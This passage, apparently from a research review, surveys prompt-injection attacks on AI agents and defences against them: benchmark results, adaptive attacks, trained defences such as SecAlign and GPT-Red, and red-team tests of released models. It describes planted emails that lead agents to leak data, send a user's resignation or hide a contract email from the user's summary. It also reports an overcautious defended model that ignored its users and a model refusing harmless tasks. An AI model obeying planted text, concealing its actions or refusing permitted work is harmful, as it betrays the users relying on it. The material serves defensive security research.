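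AgentDojo plants each attack where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see what the agent did. The benchmark does not use a language model as judge because an attack that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. It measures the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was reached.

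The last measure can understate leaks. One attack goal requires the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. Attacks with this goal succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two tasks. A run that leaked the information without booking the hotel would count as a failed attack.

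In a static test, researchers use a fixed set of attacks written in advance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran one on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate (share of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 58% |
| Spotlighting | 72% | 56% | 42% |
| Trained classifier | 41% | 21% | 8% |
| Second model (Sanitizer) | 74% | 69% | 0% |

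Spotlighting was far less effective here than in Microsoft's tests with keywords. The classifier stopped most attacks but halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The second model did much better on both counts, and *PromptArmor* also reports an attack success rate of 0.00% with GPT-4.1 as its detector. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues took their own perfect score as evidence that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

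Much of the harm from using the classifier comes from false alarms. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a classifier from the security company Protect AI flags only 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30.1% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo. Since an agent usually reads several results in one task, the classifier would stop 69.1% of tasks. Other detectors flagged almost nothing. The two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, for example, flagged 0.6% and 0.0%. However, a filter that misses most attacks can easily have a low false-alarm rate.

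Filters also do worse when the attacks change. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares fixed attacks with newly generated ones on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. In shopping tasks, the PIGuard classifier stopped all the fixed attacks, but 13.3% of the new ones succeeded. In everyday tasks, the success rate against another filter, DataFilter, rose from 32% for fixed attacks to 66.5% for new ones.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

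An adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to how the defended system behaves. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences this way. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They fall into four families:

- *Prompting*: spotlighting; "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text; and RPO, which adds wording optimised to resist jailbreaks.
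- *Training*: StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions in data, and Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks.
- *Filtering*: Protect AI's classifier, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- *Secret knowledge*: Data Sentinel and MELON.

The automated attackers proposed an attack, observed the result and tried again. On AgentDojo, they had up to 800 attempts at each of 80 scenarios. The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the automated results on AgentDojo for the defences developers can add to an existing model. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

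| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Scenarios broken by a fixed attack | Scenarios broken by adaptive attacks | Scenarios broken by adaptive attacks, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
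| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any filter tested this way would have seemed perfect. But adaptive attacks succeeded in 75% of the scenarios without a filter and in 47% to 81% with one. Some defences, notably spotlighting and PIGuard, did help GPT-5 Mini, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome them too.

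The trained defences did no better. The MetaSecAlign paper reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. Attacks on StruQ always succeeded, though they only had to make the model produce a set phrase. Circuit Breakers failed against 100% of the jailbreaks and RPO against 98%. With Data Sentinel, attackers could still make a model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without it.

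Nasr and colleagues say the trained defences failed because the training used attacks prepared beforehand. In image recognition, training produced real robustness only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. The results are therefore evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence against methods such as OpenAI's, in which an attacking model and the defenders train against each other.

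Human contestants were better attackers than the automated search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The best single contestant had a success rate of 75%. Contestants did not know which defences they faced, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, an earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, reports attacks that got past all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%.

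### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a filter that performs well on a benchmark can be expensive to use, because almost everything an agent reads is harmless. If a company's agents read one million documents and ten contain attacks, a filter that detects 99% of attacks will catch about ten of them (9.9 on average). If the filter also flags 0.1% of harmless documents, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms will be real:

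9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.01

If 1% of the documents contained attacks, the same filter would catch 9,900 of them and raise 990 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms would be real. A filter therefore looks much more practical on a benchmark where a large share of the cases contain attacks than it would be in an ordinary mailbox.

The effect of false alarms depends on how the company handles flagged documents. If the software blocks them all, the agents lose about 1,000 harmless ones, and some tasks will fail or omit something important. If an employee spends two minutes on each alarm, the review takes 34 hours to find ten attacks, and someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may well dismiss a real one. A second language model would need only about 17 minutes at one second per check, which is why companies often put a fast filter in front of a slower one, though the slower one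 can also make mistakes.

Many real filters have a false-alarm rate far above 0.1%. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many of a million tool results probes would send for a second check, if 1% were attacks and all came from applications the probes had seen in training. At the usual threshold of 0.5, an ordinary probe would send 315,000, which would take 88 hours to check at one second each. Their improved probe would send 74,000, which would take 21 hours. A stricter threshold would send fewer, and the improved probe detected 95% of attacks at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of normal results. But a stricter threshold works less well against the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, many of which read like routine office messages. Nasr and colleagues argue that classifiers could not flag these without also flagging much more harmless text.

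### Do real attackers get 800 tries?

People who defend filtering can reply that adaptive tests give attackers an unrealistic advantage. In the classifier tests, the automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who emails a company's assistant doesn't see this score, and may never find out whether the assistant read the message. The counting method also widens the gap between the fixed and adaptive results, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of up to 800 attempts worked.

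Some evidence suggests that attackers' first attempts usually fail. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested language models in 21 scenarios against automated attackers that learn from each response. The attackers' success rate on the first turn was between 0% and 1%.

But attackers often needed far fewer than 800 attempts. In the AgentDojo scenarios where the search found a successful attack, the median number of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 without a defence, 21 with PromptGuard and 46 with PIGuard. Against GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON. The filters slowed attackers down, but one person could still send 46 emails in an afternoon.

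Anyone can download PromptGuard or Protect AI's classifier, so an attacker can also test wordings on a private copy, where failed attempts alert nobody. Hiding a defence's design gives limited protection, too. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with it. These results do not measure how often an attack developed on a private copy works the first time against a real company, whose agent has different instructions and a different mailbox, though the defenders' reply depends largely on that rate.

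The other part of the reply is that a lightweight filter still removes crude attacks. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can block unsophisticated attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues also see value in filters as one layer of defence among several (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026).

How well filtering works depends on the filter. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely but nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks but only reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 26%. A second language model looks like the better filter on static tests, if the company can accept the delay.

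The contest's organisers also counted the share of all submissions that worked, which gives a rough idea of how filters perform against attackers of mixed ability. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON reduced that share from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), perhaps because the people who attacked the two versions differed in skill or practice. Contestants competing for prizes are not a representative sample of the people who send malicious emails, so a company can't use these figures to estimate what share of real attacks a filter would stop.

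Probes have not yet faced an equally hard test. Dong and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on two models, and their probes still scored at least 0.956. But their automated search selected attacks for fooling the agent, not for evading the probe, and they tried to evade the probe only by adding one sentence. Kale and Vishwanath point out that an attacker who knows about a probe can optimise text until the hidden states look harmless, but they did not test their own probe against such an attack.

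## Experiments on training models to ignore planted instructions

Training is meant to keep the model on the user's task even when a planted instruction gets past the filters. It adds no delay while the agent runs, and it lets the model use everything it knows about the task. The first published methods looked nearly perfect until researchers tested them with stronger attacks. In 2026, developers began training models on much stronger attacks, and the results have held up better.

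### Giving text different levels of authority

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so a stranger's code can reach private data. Real operating systems prevent this by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposes doing the same for sources of instructions, so that the model follows the more privileged source when two instructions conflict.

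According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), OpenAI first used example answers and human feedback to train GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instructions. The paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and treats violations at the top as more serious than those at the bottom.

An instruction hierarchy works only if other software labels each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because training makes a model give more weight to anything with a privileged label. If a mail program mislabelled a stranger's message as the user's, this training could make the model more likely to obey the message.

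*StruQ* (2024) puts instructions and data in separate slots in the model's input. Ordinary software fills the slots and deletes anything in the data that could be mistaken for a slot marker. The developers then train a model on normal examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data slot, teaching it to ignore that instruction. Untrusted text can't leave the data slot, but the model may still obey it, whereas a database would not.

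### Training on pairs of answers

StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written attacks but not automated ones. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) attributed this to StruQ's training signal, which makes the right answer more probable but barely affects the probability of any particular wrong answer, because a model can produce so many different texts. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, one that ignores the planted instruction and one that obeys it.

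In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specifies that the function should determine whether a number is prime. The data ends with a planted question about whether dinosaurs exist. The instruction and all of the data form the input, *x*. The preferred answer, *y*⁺, is the function, and the rejected answer, *y*⁻, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Nobody has to write rejected answers, because the planted question and its answer come from another example in the same dataset.

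Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, a standard formula called direct preference optimisation:

*L* = −log σ(*m*), where

*m* = β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)]

- π(*y*⁺ | *x*) is the probability that the model in training writes the function when it reads *x*. π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. The ratio exceeds 1 if training has made the function more likely.
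- The other ratio does the same for the dinosaur answer. It should fall below 1, which makes its logarithm negative and *m* larger.
- β is a constant, 0.1 in SecAlign. The smaller it is, the further the model must move from the frozen copy to reach the same loss.
- σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns *m* into a number between 0 and 1. The loss approaches zero as *m* grows.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, *m* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the log-probability of the function by 5 and lowers that of the dinosaur answer by 15. Then *m* = 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2, and the loss is about 0.13. The gradient is scaled by σ(−*m*), which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. This reduction keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

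Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign on 208 examples, counting an attack as successful if the reply began with a specified word. Hand-written attacks never succeeded. The strongest automated attacks succeeded in 1% of cases against a Mistral model and 8% against a Llama 3 model. The corresponding rates for StruQ were 27% and 45%.

### A model that ignored its user

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The resulting model completed only 6.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model, although SecAlign had earlier seemed to leave ordinary ability intact. No attack succeeded against the defended model on AgentDojo, but a model that completes so few tasks has few chances to leak anything.

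SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data during training, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's own request, and the model sometimes responded to it with an empty message. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It also trains the model on answers that the model itself generated before this training, rather than answers from an older model.

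With these changes, the Llama model completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in 1.9% of cases, down from 14.7% without a defence. The increase in completed tasks seems to be specific to this model, which had often failed to issue usable tool calls. Three other models' completion rates fell by one to two percentage points after the same training.

### How researchers broke the trained defences

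The low attack success rates for SecAlign depended on the attack. GCG, the standard automated search, decides which token changes to try using the model's gradients, which estimate how each change would affect the output. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that this guidance worked little better than trying changes at random. They designed a search that first looks for text that draws the model's internal attention towards the planted instruction. The table gives the share of 40 examples in which each search beat SecAlign.

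| Tokens the attacker could add | Llama 3, standard search | Llama 3, new search | Mistral, standard search | Mistral, new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With fifteen extra tokens, even the standard search succeeded more than three times as often against the Llama model. StruQ did worse. Pandya and colleagues ran the standard search, then the new one on the remaining examples, and broke StruQ in 38 of 40 cases on Mistral and 31 of 40 on Llama 3.

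Unlike a stranger emailing a company, these attackers had the model's weights and knew everything in its context window. The sample is also small, and 57.5% of 40 examples is compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 72%. The attacks only had to make the model produce a fixed word. Pandya and colleagues left for later work attacks that leak private data from a conversation, where the target text isn't known in advance.

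The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo without needing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues write that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection is not solved.

### GPT-Red and its opponents

SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train on simple attacks written in advance, while OpenAI trains models to invent attacks. In December 2025, OpenAI described a model that attacks its Atlas browser agent. The model tried each attack in a simulator and saw the agent's private reasoning before revising the attack. In one test, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email got the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on attacks like this.

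GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, develops this approach on a much larger scale. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Each round, as OpenAI describes it, has five steps:

1. The system chooses a task, a defending model, a place where an outsider could have written text, and a goal for the attacker, such as extracting private data.
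2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, examines the response and revises. It then submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The defender encounters the final attack partway through its task and continues from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Training then updates both models.

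The defender has to finish the task, so it can't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses.

The training also included direct injections, in which the attacker writes a chat message that tries to override the developer's instructions. Ordinary code can often determine whether such an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether the model revealed a secret number.

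GPT-Red beat human testers 84% to 13% against GPT-5.1 in indirect injection scenarios from a 2025 competition, but only part of that lead comes from its training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it first, and did much better when it could practise on the target. On ten data-theft tasks against OpenAI's Codex coding agent, GPT-Red kept finding new attacks on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5 had stalled. OpenAI notes that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

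### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Results for direct and indirect injections differ a great deal:

| Kind of injection | Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-Red's attacks | 0.05% of attempts succeeded (Sol version) |
| Direct | Text imitating the model's own reasoning | Under 10% succeeded (Sol), compared with over 95% against GPT-5.1 |
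| Indirect | Several of OpenAI's benchmarks for developer tools and browsing | Resisted over 97% |
| Indirect | New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Indirect | Human attacks saved from the same competition | None succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
| Indirect | Hard attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

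The 0.05% figure is the most striking but the least relevant to a mail assistant, because indirect injections succeed dozens of times more often. TechRepublic also points out that the percentages give the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

The last row of the table is the hardest test of what GPT-5.6 learned. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each type of task for testing, along with all tasks in which the agent works on software. In the worst of these groups, almost half of the attacks succeeded. A typical attack would succeed less often, because OpenAI chose attacks that had already worked on other models. Some of the recorded successes are grading errors, and OpenAI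 ran the tests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products. Even so, these results make the 97% on the standard benchmarks less reassuring.

### Attackers unlike the one used in training

A model trained against one attacker may still be vulnerable to another. OpenAI's tests only partly address this. The human-written attacks came from a different source than the training attacks, but they were written before GPT-5.6 existed, so they weren't adapted to it. The new attacks that were adapted to GPT-5.6 all came from GPT-Red, which had also supplied its training attacks. Results on the groups kept out of training show that resistance carries over to new tasks to some extent, but those tests didn't include a different adaptive attacker.

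*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a training method, tested on smaller open models, that gives feedback on every token of an answer. If a user asks for a function and the input also contains a planted question about dinosaurs, a deceived model often answers both. A single score for the whole answer doesn't show which part was wrong. In SecOPD, the model answers the attacked input, and a frozen copy that is given the input without the planted question rates each token of that answer. The copy assigns low probability to the words about dinosaurs, so training suppresses them and keeps the function.

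Peng and colleagues tested their method, SecOPD, with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacking model for each target. With ten attempts per example, PISmith succeeded in 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign, 61.2% against a model trained with one score per answer, and 9.0% against SecOPD. The models were versions of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba.

Two months later, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attacked the SecOPD model with a genetic search, which combines and varies its most promising attacks, and succeeded in 86.7% of examples. The genetic search had up to 800 attempts per example and PISmith only ten, which probably explains part of the difference in success rates. Even so, anyone who had seen only the PISmith result would have badly overestimated the model's security.

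SecPO changes Meta-SecAlign by training on stronger attacks and altering the loss. For each training example, an attacking model proposes eight attacks in each of 30 rounds, and training uses the best of the 240. Chen and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B.

The change to the loss corrects a flaw in how SecAlign uses the frozen copy. That copy has no defence, so it is quite likely to answer the planted question. SecAlign's loss is therefore already low once the new model is much less likely than the frozen copy to answer it. SecPO replaces π₀(*y* | *x*) with the probability that the frozen copy gives the same answer when the planted question is absent.

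For example, suppose the frozen copy gives the dinosaur answer a log-probability of −5 with the planted question and −55 without it, and gives the function the same probability in both cases. With β at 0.1, the new reference lowers *m* by 5. When SecAlign's *m* reaches 5, its pressure to change further, σ(−*m*), is below 0.01, while SecPO's *m* is 0 and its pressure is still 0.5. In a comparison without the stronger attacks, the average log-probability of rejected answers fell to about −400 under SecAlign's loss and about −700 under SecPO's.

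The table shows the share of examples in which at least one attempt succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B. None of the three attackers took part in training.

| Attacker | Meta-SecAlign | Stronger training attacks, old loss | Stronger training attacks, SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, up to 800 attempts | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Tree search, up to 800 attempts | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

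This is good evidence that resistance can carry over to other attacks. The genetic and tree searches resemble the training attacker because they all use a language model to reword an attack repeatedly. PISmith works differently, and the defended model resisted it better than it resisted the searches, although PISmith had far fewer attempts.

The resistance also carried over to agents, even though the training data contained no tool calls. The genetic search succeeded in 78.8% of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Meta-SecAlign and in 8.8% against SecPO. The SecPO figure represents seven scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 17%. On 1,838 other agent tasks with fixed attacks, the attack success rate fell from 45.9% to 7.6%.

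A model that resists planted instructions in one kind of task doesn't always resist them in another. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.2% of AgentDojo cases. But on SEP, a test in which ordinary passages contain an unrelated instruction, GPT-5 followed the planted instruction in 52.6% of cases. The instructions in SEP are mostly harmless, which may make a model less likely to ignore them.

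The attacks that still beat SecPO tended to present the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on the agent tasks, the agent also finished what the user had asked for, so a user who checked only the result might notice nothing wrong. SecPO raised the median cost of a successful attack from $2.56 to $13.20. That might deter someone sending attacks to thousands of mailboxes, but not someone who wants to steal a particular contract.

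SecPO also avoids the hardest decisions by assuming that software has already labelled each text as trusted or untrusted, and by training the model to ignore every instruction in untrusted text. But when a manager tells the assistant to do what Priya asks in her email, the model should follow the email's instructions because the user has authorised them. Chen and colleagues describe doing this reliably as an open problem.

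### Ordinary ability and the remaining safeguards

SecAlign's failure as an agent showed that a model can become safer by becoming less useful. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6 for this, on general ability and on tasks designed to reveal needless refusals, and found normal capabilities unaffected, but its announcement gives no scores. Chen and colleagues report that their SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training. It also matched the original model on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plans in response to what it reads. In the same test, Claude Opus 5 completed fewer tasks than GPT-5.5, partly because it refused harmless ones. The SecPO results suggest that training a model to resist injections need not make it less capable, at least when software labels the inputs correctly.

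Despite these gains, OpenAI says in the announcement reporting the 0.05% failure rate that it will continue human and third-party testing, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring. In the accompanying paper, OpenAI writes that robustness "remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several messages. OpenAI also uses the attacks it finds to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, so an automated attacker is useful for more than training.

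Chen and colleagues go further, arguing that their results weaken the claim that nobody can rely on a model to be secure. They still recommend combining trained models with detectors and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. They add that sandboxes can't be trusted completely either, because some that people thought were guaranteed to be secure have failed.

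## Security tests of released models

A company that buys an agent gets a finished model, often with further safeguards around it, so it can learn more from tests of released models than from experiments on research prototypes. Most of the published tests come from the developers or from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July (a system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks), contains four injection tests, and some models do well in one and badly in another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model, released in September, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also from Anthropic, announced newer models in November, so the July figures are not a current ranking.

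| Test | Who ran it | Kind of attack | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Gray Swan, with 464 participants | Adaptive: people revised attacks after seeing the agent's response | None described; organisers built the agents |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Anthropic | Static: 1,130 saved attacks | Off for Claude; other companies' models may have had some |
| Coding | Anthropic, using Gray Swan's automated attacker | Adaptive, but tuned on earlier models | Off, then probes on |
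| Computer use | Anthropic, using the same attacker | Adaptive, tuned on the test scenarios | Off, then probes on |
| Browser | Anthropic, with professional attackers | Adaptive | Off, then probes and an action-blocking classifier on |

### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Gray Swan's three-week competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes. Of 271,588 attempted injections against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. The models date from 2025 and include Meta's SecAlign and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the competition, and some of their staff co-wrote the paper.

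Each of the 41 scenarios put the agent partway through an ordinary task, such as handling email, working on a software project or operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read next. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails, and the attacker had to use a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In nearly all scenarios, code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most, a language model also judged the agent's final reply, and the attack counted as a success only if the reply hid what had happened.

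The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seventeenfold difference between models sold for the same kind of work suggests that a developer's training matters a great deal. But every model failed in some scenarios. Of the 37 scenarios counted, which exclude four that the organisers left out from a trial round, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks also accumulated at a fairly steady pace, so participants had not run out of working attacks on even the strongest models when the contest ended.

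These rates understate the risk of data theft because the concealment rule excludes harmful actions that the agent failed to hide. If a mail assistant sends a contract to a thief and mentions it in a summary, the manager can start limiting the damage, but the thief still has the contract. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment test. For Opus 4.5, 24% of harmful actions passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate.

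Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message, because the attackers could read the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A stranger writing to a company's assistant would have to guess at both. "Upper bound" is still too strong, because the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker with the same information would succeed more often.

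The rules also gave each attack only one turn. VentureBeat reports that when the company Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation. Someone who plants text on a web page usually gets no answer, so that result may not apply to most injections. But a mail assistant that replies to outsiders does let an attacker continue the conversation.

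### Attacks that work on several models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the 13 models and on two others. The 44 attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, none succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 1% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5, another strong model.

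Some of this transfer is unsurprising, since a weak model is vulnerable to many kinds of attack. Of all the attacks in the set, 53% succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is more informative, because only 16% of all the attacks succeeded against it, but at least 44% of those that had beaten Opus 4.5 did. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks that get past strong safety training exploit a weakness that many models share, probably in how they learn to follow instructions.

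That inference rests on few attacks. A success rate of 44% in 44 attacks is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 58%. Participants could also adapt ideas that had worked on one model for use on others, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. Still, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Separate flaws in each company's training would not easily explain that.

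Transfer weakens the argument that real attackers don't get hundreds of tries, because an attacker can develop an attack on a rented model and send only the finished version. A finished attack also does far better than an average attempt. When the researchers reran attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. The 0.5% rate therefore applies to an attacker who is still searching, not to one who already has an attack that worked on the same model in a similar situation.

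Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them, as well as train models better. Their evidence supports that advice for the models they tested, but less strongly for newer models, which have much lower attack success rates.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan and its partners later collected attacks on 28 new scenarios, whose goals include stealing private data, destroying files and making payments the user didn't intend. They built a benchmark from 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic now uses it instead of an older benchmark, on which several releases of Claude models had scored too well to be told apart.

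The table compares the reported results with what the repeated-attempt formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, would give for 15 independent attempts.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Opus 5 had the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate among other companies' models, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 20.8%, about the same as its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%.

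Anthropic's results call for caution because it was comparing its own product with its competitors'. However, it tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may include some, so this difference would, if anything, favour the competitors. The single-attempt rate for Sol is also close to the 2.94% to 3.77% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 in its own tests of indirect injection.

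The larger doubt is about the absolute rates. The attacks date from early 2026, before Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 existed, and nobody adapted them to either model. After the earlier competition, the organisers gave each AI company the attacks on its own models for robustness research. If companies received the newer attacks too, they may have trained on material resembling the test. A new attacker who studied Opus 5 would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

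For Opus 5, the reported 2.0% is not far below the 3.0% expected if attempts were independent. Rounding accounts for much of the gap, since a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would be reported as 0.2% but would give 2.2%. For Sol, the gap is much too large to come from rounding and probably reflects the mix of easy and hard scenarios.

Fifteen attempts is also an arbitrary place to stop. If each attempt against Opus 5 had the same independent chance of success, the 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts would rise to about 13% after 100. The real figure could be lower, because the easiest scenarios fall early. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates against that model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The real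 figure for Opus 5 could also be higher if an attacker learns between attempts, which tests using saved attacks cannot measure.

### Coding and computer use

Two of Anthropic's tests use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and advice from people. It made 200 attempts in each scenario. When Opus 5 worked on software and could reason before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The number of scenarios breached matters more to a company protecting one valuable system from an attacker who can keep trying.

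The success rate was much lower than the 7.03% recorded against the previous model, Opus 4.8. Part of the drop may come from the test's design, because Anthropic trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, and did not retrain it for Opus 5. Attacks adapted to Opus 5 would probably succeed more often, as adaptive attacks did in tests by Nasr and colleagues.

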